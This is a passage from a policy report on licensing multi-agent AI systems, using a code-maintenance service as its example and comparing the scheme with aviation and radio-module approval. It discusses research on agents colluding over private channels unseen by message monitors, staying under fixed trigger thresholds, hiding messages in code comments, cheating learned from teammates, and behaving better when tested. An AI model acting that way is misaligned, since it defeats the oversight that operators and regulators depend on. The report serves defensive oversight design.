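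Message rates also need a limit. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that changing the layout also changes how much agents communicate, unless the designer fixes a message budget separately. Agents in the Navier–Stokes project each sent about 3.4 messages per hour, which gives a rough idea of normal traffic. But a rate limit would have been a poor defence against the Hugging Face breach, where the unsanctioned board carried only about 58 messages and files per agent. If the licence had listed the permitted links, the first of those messages would have violated it.

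The integrator should keep a log of messages, which should be in ordinary language or a listed data format. Otherwise agents could develop abbreviations that nobody else understands, and even a complete log would be useless.

A link between two separately licensed systems should appear in both licences, so that neither company can open the link alone. The licence condition could restrict the link to requests and results, because an outside system that regularly sends or receives instructions may belong inside the licensed system's boundary. Either company should be able to cut the link without the other's consent.

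### Choosing the layout of links

If all 200 agents in the example may communicate with one another, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links. If all messages go through the coordinator, there are 199. A third layout puts the agents into ten fully connected groups of 20, each with one representative that may contact the other nine through monitored gateways. That makes 10 × 190 = 1,900 links inside the groups and 45 between groups, or 1,945 in all.

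| Layout | Links | Longest route | Resilience | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All connected | 19,900 | 1 step | Losing one agent leaves the other 199 in contact | Very difficult, as any pair can exchange messages directly |
| One coordinator | 199 | 2 steps | Losing the coordinator stops all communication | Easy, as everything passes one point |
| Ten groups | 1,945 | 3 steps | Losing a representative cuts off one group of 20 | Easy between groups, but each group needs its own log |

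Speed depends on more than the number of steps. A coordinator that has to read reports from 199 agents can become a bottleneck. Doubling a fully connected system from 200 agents to 400 roughly quadruples the number of links, to 79,800.

Experiments suggest that the best arrangement of agents depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning game where each step depends on the last, a team whose agents worked in isolation scored 70 per cent lower than a single agent. On repairing real software, the task closest to code maintenance, every kind of team scored 2 to 15 per cent lower. The teams had at most four agents and used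 2025 models, so these percentages are a poor guide to a service with 200 agents running newer models.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested networks of 4 to 100 agents in which each could contact only its neighbours. When the whole network had to agree on one value, only the fully connected layout succeeded consistently. It needed three rounds, and at 100 agents it used about 2.6 million tokens, while one sparser layout used 10.7 million and failed. But when agents only had to pair up with a neighbour, the fully connected layout did badly, with a success rate of 24 per cent at 50 agents, compared with 80 per cent for a hierarchy.

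Code maintenance is mostly local work, since an agent can usually repair one repository without consulting the agents repairing the others. An authority could therefore forbid full connection here without much loss, but it shouldn't forbid all communication. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites an experiment with the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays off only if the other player cooperates too. Allowing agents to exchange non-binding messages raised cooperation from zero to 96.7 per cent.

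### How errors and collusion spread

The coordinator is the most dangerous place for an error to start. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false but plausible notice about a data source in teams built with six common frameworks. In five of the six, it eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of them in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. In fully connected teams, the error spread almost everywhere within three steps, which would leave little time for a person to notice and react.

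Xie and colleagues also give a formula for whether a small error will grow. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts an error from one neighbour in a round, and δ the chance that an agent which holds the error drops it. The error grows at first if

βρ > δ,

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who can send messages to whom. It measures how well connected the network is, giving extra weight to links with agents that themselves have many links. For the three layouts of the example, ρ works out as follows:

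- all connected: 199;
- one coordinator: √199, or about 14.1;
- ten groups: about 19.8.

If β were 1 per cent, agents would have to drop 14 per cent of errors a round in the coordinator layout, and about 20 per cent in the ten groups, to stop errors growing. In the fully connected layout they would have to drop 199 per cent, which is impossible. The ten groups therefore contain errors almost as well as a single coordinator, despite having nearly ten times as many links.

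The values that Xie and colleagues fitted to their experiments are much worse. β was between 37 and 92 per cent, and δ was at most 2.5 per cent. With that δ, even the coordinator layout would need a β below 0.18 per cent to stop errors. The experiments used small teams, so the figures may not carry over to 200 agents, but they suggest that a good layout slows errors down without stopping them.

The messages also need checking. Xie and colleagues tested software that splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on the claims that the record supports and sends back those that the record contradicts. It can then check the remaining claims against outside evidence, or mark them as unverified. One setting does the resource-intensive checks only for coordinators and other influential agents. The software kept the planted error out of the final result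 in at least 89 per cent of runs. A licence could require similar checks at every gateway, though failure in up to one run in nine would be far too frequent for a hospital.

Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, fully connected agents 7.8 times and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that a single agent failed. An authority that wrote the larger figures into a condition would therefore greatly overstate how much the layout affects the result.

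The evidence that private links encourage collusion is weaker. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative task a private channel without telling them to favour themselves. In 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over the other agents. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would show a gain by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. The channel also let the pair communicate more, so secrecy may not have caused the gains.

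When the pair was instructed to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Success also depended on what the agents controlled. In a simulated hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably achieved their goals, while groups of ordinary departments often failed.

The results are a reason not to rely on message logs alone. In the first experiment, an AI judge that read the messages raised its suspicion score by a point or more, on a scale from 0 to 5, for only two of the 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore measure what agents do as well as what they write. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly. Conditions requiring such checks would be reasonable even if private channels prove less harmful than the headline figure implies, because an ordinary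 business service rarely needs private channels.

### Compartments, triggers and emergency slowing

Tomašev and colleagues propose structural controls for markets in which many agents trade and work together. They worry mainly that the agents' collective abilities could grow suddenly, but a licence could apply the same controls to a smaller system.

1. **Compartments.** The operator divides the agents into groups by function and blocks direct contact between some of the groups. An agent that runs code, for example, can't call an agent that has access to data. It has to send its request through a monitored gateway, which is deliberately slower or more expensive than a direct call. Access to the outside world also goes through approved interfaces instead of the open web.
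2. **Limits triggered by measurements.** Software watches for warning signs, such as one group taking most of the computing power, an agent creating others unusually fast, or a sudden rise in scores on standard tests. If a measurement passes its threshold, the software automatically quarantines the agents involved and restricts their resources.
3. **Emergency slowing or shutdown.** If the problem continues, the operator disables the riskiest functions, such as tools for self-modification, and slows all interactions. The final step is to pause everything that isn't essential. The agents resume full operation only after the operator has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

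The third step resembles the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Halting agents is harder because stopping one doesn't stop the work it has delegated to others. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore have the operator track every delegated task. A sudden stop could also leave a customer of the code-maintenance service with half-updated software, so the licence should require agents to finish or reverse any installation in progress.

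Compartments and rate limits are ordinary tools of computer security, but the triggers are much less certain. Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds for them and acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. False alarms could be a serious problem. If software checks each of the 200 agents once a minute, it makes 288,000 checks a day, and an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce about three false alarms daily. The first response should therefore be mild enough that the company won't be tempted to switch the trigger off.

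Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for instance by spreading a burst of messages over a longer period. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to use changing, hidden measures for this reason. The authority can't hide a licence's conditions from the company that must obey them, but the company can keep the trigger levels out of anything its agents can read. The authority could also publish the limits and keep secret only what it checks during inspections.

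### An illustrative licence schedule

The schedule below is invented, and nobody has tested its numbers. It divides the code-maintenance service into nine groups of 20 agents that read and change code, and a tenth group of 20 that plans the work and writes to customers. The coordinator belongs to the tenth group and represents it. The code groups don't need to contact each other, so the service needs only nine of the 45 possible links between groups. Including links within groups, the total is 1,909. The service's four tools are a code editor, a test runner, a search tool that shows which repositories use a piece of shared code, and email.

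| Subject | Condition | What an inspector does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Components | Only the eight listed components, in the listed versions and with the listed instructions | Compares the list with the running system |
| Privileges | Code groups have the editor and test runner; the tenth group has search and email; no agent has tools from both sets | Reads the permissions and attempts a forbidden action |
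| Human approval | A named person approves changes to login, payment or personal-data code, and any email to a new address; at most 12 decisions an hour per person | Compares approval times with installation and sending times |
| New and modified agents | Only fixed code in the coordinating program starts agents; no agent edits another | Instructs a test agent to start a copy |
| Agents at work | 200 at once, counting every running copy | Counts them without notice |
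| Rate of creation | 300 starts an hour, including replacements | Reads the start log |
| Computing | 10^17 FLOP per repository; 2×10^20 FLOP per day | Compares reported use with the cloud provider's records |
| Links | 1,900 inside groups and nine through gateways | Attempts to send a message on a forbidden route |
| Shared files | One agent at a time can write to a repository; groups share no other storage | Lists everyone who can read or write each store |
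| Message rates | 30 an hour per agent inside a group; 60 an hour each way at a gateway | Compares the log with network traffic |
| Readability | Ordinary language or a listed format; logs kept for 12 months; software checks all gateway messages and staff read 1 per cent | Reads a random sample |
| Other licensed systems | Listed systems only; requests and results, but no instructions | Compares the two licences |
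| Slowing | If starts or messages exceed three times their usual rate for ten minutes, their limits halve automatically | Triggers the rule in a drill |
| Isolation | If an agent uses an unlisted link or tool, its group loses outside contact within one minute | Triggers the rule in a drill |
| Shutdown | If this happens in three groups, or to the coordinator, the service finishes or reverses current installations and pauses; the company informs the authority within 24 hours | Triggers the rule in a drill |
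| Leaked secrets | Fewer than one leak per 10,000 reports, with all 200 agents running | Reviews the tests and repeats a sample |
| Expiry of numbers | All numerical limits lapse after 12 months unless the authority renews them | Checks the date |

The limits leave some room for busy periods. If the service starts a new agent for each of 2,000 repositories a day, it averages about 83 starts an hour, well below the limit of 300. At the maximum rate, the nine gateways would carry 25,920 messages a day, so the staff who read 1 per cent of them would read about 260.

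The coordinator is still the weak point, because every code group takes instructions from it. The gateways should check its messages more strictly than other agents', as one setting of Xie and colleagues' software does. If the coordinator fails, the code groups can finish the repositories they already have, which gives the company some time to replace it.

These conditions would be excessive for a customer with a small website. For a hospital, the authority might require a person to approve every installation and allow far fewer installations each day.

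### Design rules and performance rules

Most of the rules in the schedule are design rules, which specify how the company builds and runs its service. The limit on leaked secrets is a performance rule, which sets a result and leaves the method to the company. Building codes use both kinds. A code can require a fire door to be a certain thickness, or require it to resist fire for 30 minutes.

Design rules are easier to inspect, but they go out of date. Some systems already create a new layout for each task, as *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes, and a fixed list of permitted links would prohibit them even if they were safer. Computing limits go out of date too. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that as hardware improves, a fixed cap will cover smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips, while better algorithms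 may make the cap too high or largely irrelevant.

A company can also obey a design rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the licence permits only 199 links, all to the coordinator, but every agent can read and write the same folder. Any agent can then leave a note for any other, so the service again has 19,900 possible routes for information. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a shared message pool among the four typical structures for communication between agents, so this would be a normal way to build a system. Orogat and colleagues excluded shared storage from their experiments because it would have made every layout equally dense. Vaid's agents also learned how to cheat from a shared record of code.

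The service can't ban shared files, because its agents' job is to edit them. An agent could hide a message in a comment in the customer's program. Giving each repository to one agent at a time and keeping each group's storage separate would limit how many agents could read it. Clearing temporary files between tasks would remove another way to pass messages. An agent that later works on the same repository could still find the comment, so the condition makes this kind of communication slower and easier to trace but doesn't eliminate it.

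Performance rules avoid this problem, since a leaked password counts as a leak whichever route it took. But it is hard to prove that leaks are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a leak, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. If a run of one agent costs four US cents, as at iFood, 30,000 runs of the full team of 200 would cost $240,000. Even then, the test would show only how the agents behave on the tester's tasks.

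The authority also cannot reliably predict a system's performance from its design. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts performance from the AI model's abilities, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. It picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of new cases, but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. An integrator might use such a model to choose an arrangement, but it is too imprecise to replace a test of the finished system.

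A sensible licence would use design rules where a breach is easy to see and the reason for the rule is unlikely to change. Separating the code from the email tool is a good example, because it blocks the most direct route for a leak however capable the models become. For layouts and numerical limits, the authority should let the company propose an alternative that performs at least as well in the same tests. A company that wanted a new layout for each task could then list in its application the links that the software may never create, such as one from a code group directly to the email tool. The inspector would check that list instead of the 1,909 permitted links.

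## Licensing a part for use in many systems

The illustrative schedule covers one service, but a part licence may have to cover hundreds. Neither the authority nor the component's maker can foresee all those services, so the licence has to state what it assumes about the rest of the service. Integrators can then check whether their services match those assumptions.

A usable part licence would contain five things. For the email tool in the code-maintenance service, they might be:

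- identity and version: the maker's name, the version number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the program file;
- tested properties: the tool refuses to send anything to an address that isn't on the customer's list;
- assumptions about the surroundings: only the integrator's staff can change the list;
- forbidden combinations: no agent that can read customers' code may use the tool;
- information owed to integrators: test results, known faults and notice of new versions.

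Services that share one examination can afford much more thorough testing. Suppose 300 services use the same model, and each produces 10,000 reports a month that need a secret removed. A leak rate of one in 10,000 means one leak a month per service, or 300 in total. Cutting the total to three would take a rate of one in a million, and a tester would need about 3 million trials without a leak to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. At iFood's four US cents a run, the trials would cost $120,000. That is $400 per service if all 300 can rely on the same results, but the total rises to $36 million if every integrator has to repeat the trials.

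The saving is real only if the results hold in all 300 services. Two American regimes for physical parts have dealt with this problem for years.

### Aircraft equipment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes minimum performance standards, called technical standard orders, for particular kinds of aircraft equipment, such as seats and collision-avoidance systems. A manufacturer whose equipment meets one can apply for a technical standard order authorisation, which approves its design and production. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical Standard Order Approvals* (2012), the applicant must certify that the equipment meets the standard, submit technical data and run an adequate quality system. The FAA may inspect the applicant's facilities and witness tests, including at suppliers.

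The authorisation doesn't allow anyone to install the equipment. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that installation requires a separate approval, and that the installer must show that the equipment meets the safety requirements for the particular aircraft model.

According to the FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011), where a part's approved data matches a requirement for the aircraft, the installer doesn't have to substantiate it further and the FAA doesn't evaluate it again. For example, the standard for seats includes strength and flammability tests that also cover the components of a built-in entertainment screen, so the installer doesn't have to repeat those tests.

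The installer still has to deal with anything the authorisation leaves open:

- **Other requirements.** The standard may not address everything that the rules for the aircraft demand.
- **Missing functions.** Some equipment meets only part of a standard. In one FAA example, a company makes an antenna for a collision-avoidance system to work with another company's computer. The installer must show that the two work together.
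- **Extra functions.** Apart from tests that the standard already required, the installer needs approval for functions outside the standard, such as the seat's entertainment.
- **New versions.** Under the eCFR's *§ 21.619 Design changes*, the manufacturer can make minor changes without further approval. Whoever holds the approval for the aircraft must work out whether each change affects it, and should keep a list of acceptable versions.

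The regime is also a good model for what a part's maker should tell integrators. The FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017) tells manufacturers of aircraft electronics to list the software and hardware versions that work with their equipment. If they haven't shown that the equipment will work once installed, they must list the tests the installer has to run. They must also give the FAA and installers a summary of unresolved software problems. Before approval, they must fix any problem that could affect safety.

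When the FAA revises a standard, a manufacturer can usually go on making equipment to the old one. That rule would suit AI badly because tests of AI models go out of date within months. A part licence for a model should therefore have an expiry date.

### Radio modules

A transmitter module is a self-contained radio that manufacturers build into other products, such as the Wi-Fi unit in a laptop. In 2007, the FCC adopted formal rules for approving modules. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2007), the main benefit is that manufacturers don't need a new authorisation each time they put the same transmitter in a different product.

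The conditions for approval make the module behave much the same whatever surrounds it. The eCFR's *§ 15.212 Modular transmitters* requires the module to have its own shielding and power regulation. Any data inputs must have buffers, so the module stays within the legal limits even if the product feeds it data too fast. The maker must test the module outside any other device, with a specified type of antenna, and supply instructions. If the module's identification label is hidden inside the product, the outside of the product needs a label too.

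The FCC's *Modular Transmitter Integration Guide* (2019) sets out what remains for the company that makes the finished product:

| Subject | What the module's approval saves | What the product maker still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channels and modes | Retesting every setting | Spot-check the finished product |
| Transmitter power | Retesting, if the approval relies on power measured at the antenna connection | Otherwise, check that installation hasn't changed the strength of the signal |
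| Stray emissions | Repeating the full stand-alone tests | Measure them with all the product's transmitters on at once |
| Distance from people | A new assessment, if the product meets the stated conditions | Confirm that users stay far enough away, often at least 20 cm |
| The product's other electronics | Nothing | Test and authorise them separately |

The assembler needs to check the product with all transmitters on, because two modules can each comply and still interfere with each other. It doesn't have to file the results, but it may not sell a product that exceeds the limits. Under the 2007 order, the assembler is responsible for such interactions, and each module's approval holder is responsible for the module. An assembler that alters a module takes over responsibility for it and needs a new authorisation.

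A model and its scaffold are most like a split module, in which the radio circuitry and the unit that controls it are separate pieces. Manufacturers can mix pieces from different companies, but they have to test each combination as a system, in a product typical of its intended use. The module must also not operate until it has verified that the FCC authorised its two pieces together. A part licence for a model could name the approved scaffolds, and the scaffold could check the model's fingerprint before starting.

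The FCC can grant a limited approval to a module that doesn't meet all the conditions. The approval might, for instance, allow the module only in certain products or only outdoors. *KDB 996369* (Szeliga, 2023), a presentation by a member of the FCC's staff, describes a limited approval for modules that can't be tested alone, available when the same company makes the module and a series of similar products. An AI authority could do the same for a developer that supplies both model and scaffold.

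The system has had trouble with integrators who don't understand or follow the conditions. Szeliga (2023), in *KDB PUB 996369 Modules*, reports that companies put modules approved for use at a distance from people into products worn on the body, and the United States refused entry to some of those products. The early regulators had assumed that integrators would know about radio. Another member of the FCC's staff, Hermes (2023), in *996369 D03 Module Integration Instructions & TCB Review*, ranks poor readability as the most common problem with module instructions, and also reports missing detail and vague conditions. Many companies that assemble AI agents would have less relevant expertise than a radio manufacturer, so they would need clearer instructions.

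A banned part can also disqualify the whole product. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2025), the FCC stopped authorising devices that contain modules on its list of prohibited equipment. A 2026 FCC order extended the ban to certain hardware components that contain logic. An AI authority could use the same approach to keep a banned model out of licensed services, even when the model's developer is abroad.

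### Autonomy certificates for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate that would state how independently an agent may act. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program can run unsupervised all day. Their five levels depend on the user's role, shown here for an agent that repairs code:

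| Level | User's role | How the repair would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | A programmer plans and makes the repair, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the programmer can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for advice and preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
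| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the programmer can only read the log or switch it off |

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. A third party would then run its own private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest the third party could be a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. If the agent passed, the certificate would go into its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

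Feng and colleagues sketch a test, an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester sets a pass mark and first has the agent try a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches the mark on all the main tasks is at level 5. Otherwise, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and gets more involved each round until the agent passes. The user can be a person or another AI. The tester assigns the level based on a record of the help the agent received. Testing a level 1 agent takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

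The certificate sets a maximum on the agent's independence, but this procedure finds the minimum help the agent needs to succeed, so it doesn't quite test whether the agent stays within the limit. Suppose an agent sometimes installs changes without asking and often gets them wrong. It might fail alone, pass with a collaborator and be rated level 2, even though it exceeds that level's limit. Testers would also have to give the agent opportunities to act without permission and count how often it takes them.

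The certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in one operating environment. If the developer added a tool that can change a database, or moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate would need renewal, though a minor update could be processed faster. The certificate would therefore be much narrower than the approval of a radio module, which can go into many different products.

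Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help developers choose agents that work well together. If every agent were at level 1, they would all wait for somebody to assign them tasks. If every agent were at level 5, they might communicate very little, which would make the system hard to steer or audit. Feng and colleagues think a mixture of levels, or many level 2 agents, would be more useful.

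The most important detail for a licensing authority is that an agent's "user" can be another agent. In the code-maintenance service, the coordinator is the user of all 199 specialists. If the specialists had level 4 certificates and the coordinator had a level 5 certificate, the coordinator would approve the specialists' work and no human would approve anything. A licence that relies on these levels should specify which approvals must come from a human.

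### Where the comparison with physical parts fails

An engineer can measure the frequency and power of a radio module's signal and compare them with legal limits. A general-purpose model produces text, and no measurement of the text alone can show whether it is safe, because the same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, a command that deletes a folder is routine in a sandbox but may be disastrous on a hospital's server.

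A language model's inputs are a bigger problem. A radio module's buffers keep its signal within the limits whatever data arrives, which is the main reason a stand-alone test result still applies when the module is installed in other products. Nobody can give a similar guarantee for a language model. Its instructions, the customer's files and other agents' messages all reach it as text, and any of them may change what it does next. A stand-alone test would miss the cheating that Vaid's agents picked up from teammates, yet every integrator would rely on the test result.

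Aircraft electronics are a closer comparison, because they contain complex software that nobody can test exhaustively. The FAA relies partly on how the manufacturer developed the software and partly on a specific standard for what the equipment should do. A general-purpose model has no such standard, because it has no single purpose. An authority could write a standard for repairing code, but then almost everything else the model can do would be an extra function. The FAA allows extra functions if they don't interfere with the main one. With a model, the extra functions may be the main danger, and the integrator can't remove them the way it could leave out an unwanted screen.

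Radio modules also differ from AI models in practical ways. An integrator can read the label on a module, but may not notice when a developer replaces a model that runs on the developer's own server. Kaplan also warns that AI models may behave better when they detect a test, which radio modules don't do.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, conclude that the evidence should belong to each deployment, meaning a particular agent in a particular company's configuration. They point out that the same product is a different risk in a test environment with read-only access than with passwords to live systems. Their draft defines the scope of a deployment D as

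S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C),

where T is the level of autonomy, O the conditions in which the agent works, A⁺ and A⁻ the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C the controls that contain it. A model's developer can provide evidence for some of these entries but can't fill in most of them, because the integrator chooses the agent's tools, permissions and controls. A supplier's assessment can therefore reduce the cost of a deployment's profile without replacing it.

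Hsu and colleagues do let one kind of approval carry over, from a platform to the agents built on it. Some banks have platforms on which staff build their own agents; BNY reports that 20,000 employees do so. The platform's owner could guarantee that no agent built on it can exceed a certain level of autonomy, take certain actions or reach data outside its authorised context. Every agent's profile would refer to that guarantee, and if the guarantee failed, all the profiles would become void. The guarantee covers only these limits, so an agent could stay within them and still do its work badly.

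This suggests which parts are best suited to reuse. A tool that blocks unlisted email addresses is much like a radio module, because its rule applies whatever the agent writes. A scaffold with fixed permissions can offer a similar guarantee, as can a licensed data centre like those Microsoft proposes. Licensing a model as a part can spare integrators some tests of the model's abilities, but it gives little assurance about how the model will behave in a new system.

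### A part licence for one model

The following invented licence covers the model used by the 180 agents that read and change code in the code-maintenance service. Any other integrator could use the model on the same terms.

| Subject | Term | Can anyone verify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Fingerprint of the weights; training compute of 6×10^24 FLOP; version of the developer's safety filters | Partly: the authority can check its own copy, but an integrator can't easily check one on a remote server |
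| Permitted use | Reading, changing and testing code, with two named scaffolds | Yes |
| Tested property: secrets | An agent working alone leaks a secret in fewer than one report per million | Yes, for the kinds of code in the test |
| Tested property: honesty | An agent working alone reports a faulty test, instead of cheating, at least 99 per cent of the time | Yes, for the kinds of task in the test |
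| Assumption: hostile text | No file contains hidden instructions that the model would follow | **Not yet:** testers can try known attacks but can't rule out new ones |
| Assumption: groups | Agents remain as honest in a group as they are alone | **Not yet** from the model alone: the integrator has to test the group |
| Assumption: real use | The model behaves the same in real work as in tests | **Not yet** |
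| Assumption: hidden abilities | No other scaffold or data would give the model a dangerous ability | **Not yet** |
| Forbidden combinations | No email or web access; no further training; no memory shared between customers | Yes: an inspector can read the permissions and try to break them |
| Autonomy | Level 4 at most, with a person approving changes to login, payment and personal-data code | Partly: logs record who approved a change but not how carefully |
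| Information for integrators | Test methods and results, unresolved faults, a kit for repeating the tests, and 30 days' notice of a new version | Yes |
| Label | Each service displays the licence number and a statement that the licence doesn't approve the service | Yes |
| Expiry | 12 months | Yes |

The four unverified assumptions need different treatment. The ban on certain combinations reduces the danger from hostile text, because the agents have no email or web access through which they could leak a password. The agents could still put a harmful change into the customer's code. A person would review that change if it affected logins, payments or personal data, but 95 per cent of changes in the earlier example don't affect any of these.

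The integrator can be required to test the assumption about groups, just as a manufacturer has to test a product with all its transmitters on. The developer's kit would make this testing cheaper, and a service that uses only one agent at a time could skip it.

Differences between tests and real use may emerge only with experience. A part licence helps here because the developer can collect fault reports from every service that uses the model, as the FAA expects equipment manufacturers to do. A fault that appears once a year in each of 300 services would give the developer nearly six reports a week, but a single integrator would be unlikely to recognise the pattern.

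Hidden abilities are the hardest to deal with, because conditions on honest integrators would not stop someone who had stolen the weights. The authority might accept this risk for a modestly capable model that does routine code repair. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the authority should refuse it a general part licence. It could still approve the model for particular systems after examining each whole system, provided the developer could keep the weights secure.

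## Licensing a whole built from approved parts, and approving later changes

Suppose the code-maintenance company wins contracts with hospitals and now needs a system licence. All eight of its components have part licences, so the authority has already seen most of the evidence about them. It still has to check whether the service runs them under the operating conditions those licences assume. It also has to decide how to handle changes to components, which could happen every week.

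### From part licences to a system licence

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. The authority confirms that each part licence is in force, covers the version in use and permits this kind of work.
2. The integrator lists every assumption and forbidden combination in the eight licences, and names the feature of the service that satisfies each one.
3. The integrator tests whatever the second step leaves open, with all 200 agents running and with the permissions they will have in use.
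4. The authority records the configuration it has approved, including versions, standing instructions, permissions, links, the maximum number of agents and the test results.

The second step will probably catch the most faults for the least money. The company's list might include these four entries:

| Term in a part licence | What the service does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email tool: only the integrator's staff can change the address list | No agent has permission to edit the list | Satisfied |
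| Code model: no email or web access | The code groups have only an editor and a test runner | Not satisfied, because the test runner can reach the internet |
| Code model: no memory shared between customers | The coordinator keeps one set of notes for all the hospitals and quotes from it in its instructions | Not satisfied until the company splits the notes |
| Code model: agents stay as honest in a group as they are alone | Nothing in the design settles this | Needs a group test |

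The second entry is easy to miss because every document about it could be accurate. A test runner runs the customer's tests, which are ordinary programs that can open network connections, so an agent with no web tool could write a "test" that sends a password to a stranger. The company could fix this by cutting the test runner off from the network. Some tests need third-party packages, so the company would also need to keep a local copy of them that agents can read but not change.

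Where a permission settles an entry, a quick inspection can take the place of thousands of trials.

### Four ways to combine approvals

The authority also needs a rule for how much a part's approval counts towards the approval of the whole. There are four main options.

| Rule | How it works | Where it suits | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic inheritance | Approved parts make an approved system | Parts that behave the same in any surroundings, such as a filter that blocks unlisted email addresses | Two safe parts can make an unsafe pair |
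| Strictest condition wins | Where licences differ, the tightest term binds the whole system | Terms on a single scale, such as levels of autonomy | Some quantities add up, and some terms conflict |
| Review of differences | The authority examines only what differs from the setting in which the part passed | A familiar part in a slightly new setting | Somebody has to notice the difference |
| Full review | The authority examines everything afresh | New kinds of system that could do severe harm | It is slow and repeats work |

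ControlAI's application licence would rely on automatic inheritance for most applications. This rule takes little work to apply, but under it the hospital service would have been approved with its test runner still connected to the internet.

The strictest-condition rule is almost as easy to apply. If one model's licence allowed level 4 autonomy and the other's allowed only level 3, the whole service would be limited to level 3. But the rule fails for quantities that add up, such as spending by the two payment agents that share a budget. It also doesn't work when two terms conflict. One licence might require the company to delete message logs after 30 days to protect patients, while another requires it to keep them for 12 months so that inspectors can read them. Neither term is stricter than the other, so an official has to choose.

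A review of differences depends on an honest and complete description. An integrator that confused "no web tool" with "no web access" would have reported no difference, and the reviewer would have had no reason to look at the test runner.

An authority can apply different rules to different parts of a licence. In the hospital service, it could let the email filter's approval carry over automatically and apply the strictest term on autonomy. It could review differences in how the company uses the models, and reserve full review for how the 200 agents behave as a group.

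### How aviation approves modular electronics

Older aircraft had a separate box of electronics for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions run on shared computers, and different companies may supply the computers and the programs. The FAA's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* warns that one fault may disable several functions, and that separately developed programs may not behave as intended when they run together.

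The FAA's current circular, *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), accepts a procedure from DO-297, a 2005 document by the aviation standards body RTCA. Companies may propose another method, as they may in Europe, where EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of safety.

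DO-297 divides the work into six tasks. The right-hand column below suggests an equivalent for AI.

| Task | In an aircraft | In the hospital service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Module | A shared computer or its operating system | The scaffold |
| 2. Application | A program that runs on the module | One model in that scaffold, with its tools |
| 3. System | All the programs on the shared computers | The coordinator and all 199 specialists |
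| 4. Aircraft | The system installed in an aircraft | The service connected to a hospital's computers |
| 5. Change | A new version of a module or program | A new version of a model or tool |
| 6. Reuse | The same part in another project | The same part in another company's service |

The FAA won't accept a higher level until it has accepted everything below it. A supplier can ask for an acceptance letter for a module or application, which makes the evidence easier to reuse. The letter applies to one exact configuration, and its data sheet records the supplier's assumptions, the part's limitations and the work left for the integrator. The FAA issues these letters only for parts that belong to an actual aircraft or engine project. It never issues them for a whole system or its installation, and nobody can reuse evidence accepted at those levels. An AI authority that copied this approach would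 reuse evidence about models and tools but require fresh evidence for each new kind of installation.

For a reused part, the FAA applies different rules to different kinds of evidence:

- If the part is unchanged and the new use is within its stated limits, the FAA normally accepts it without a second look at the evidence. An official with a specific concern can still ask for the relevant data.
- If a vibration or temperature test used conditions that don't match the new aircraft, the integrator has to justify the difference or repeat that aspect of the test.
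- If software moves to a different processor, the company has to show again that it meets all the objectives. A processor from the same family still counts as different.

These correspond to automatic inheritance, a review of differences and something close to a full review. The draft also contains a version of the strictest-condition rule, which requires a configuration file to meet the same software standard as the component that uses it. This is a good precedent for AI, where a standing instruction may look like just a setting but make agents much less honest, as it did in Vaid's experiments.

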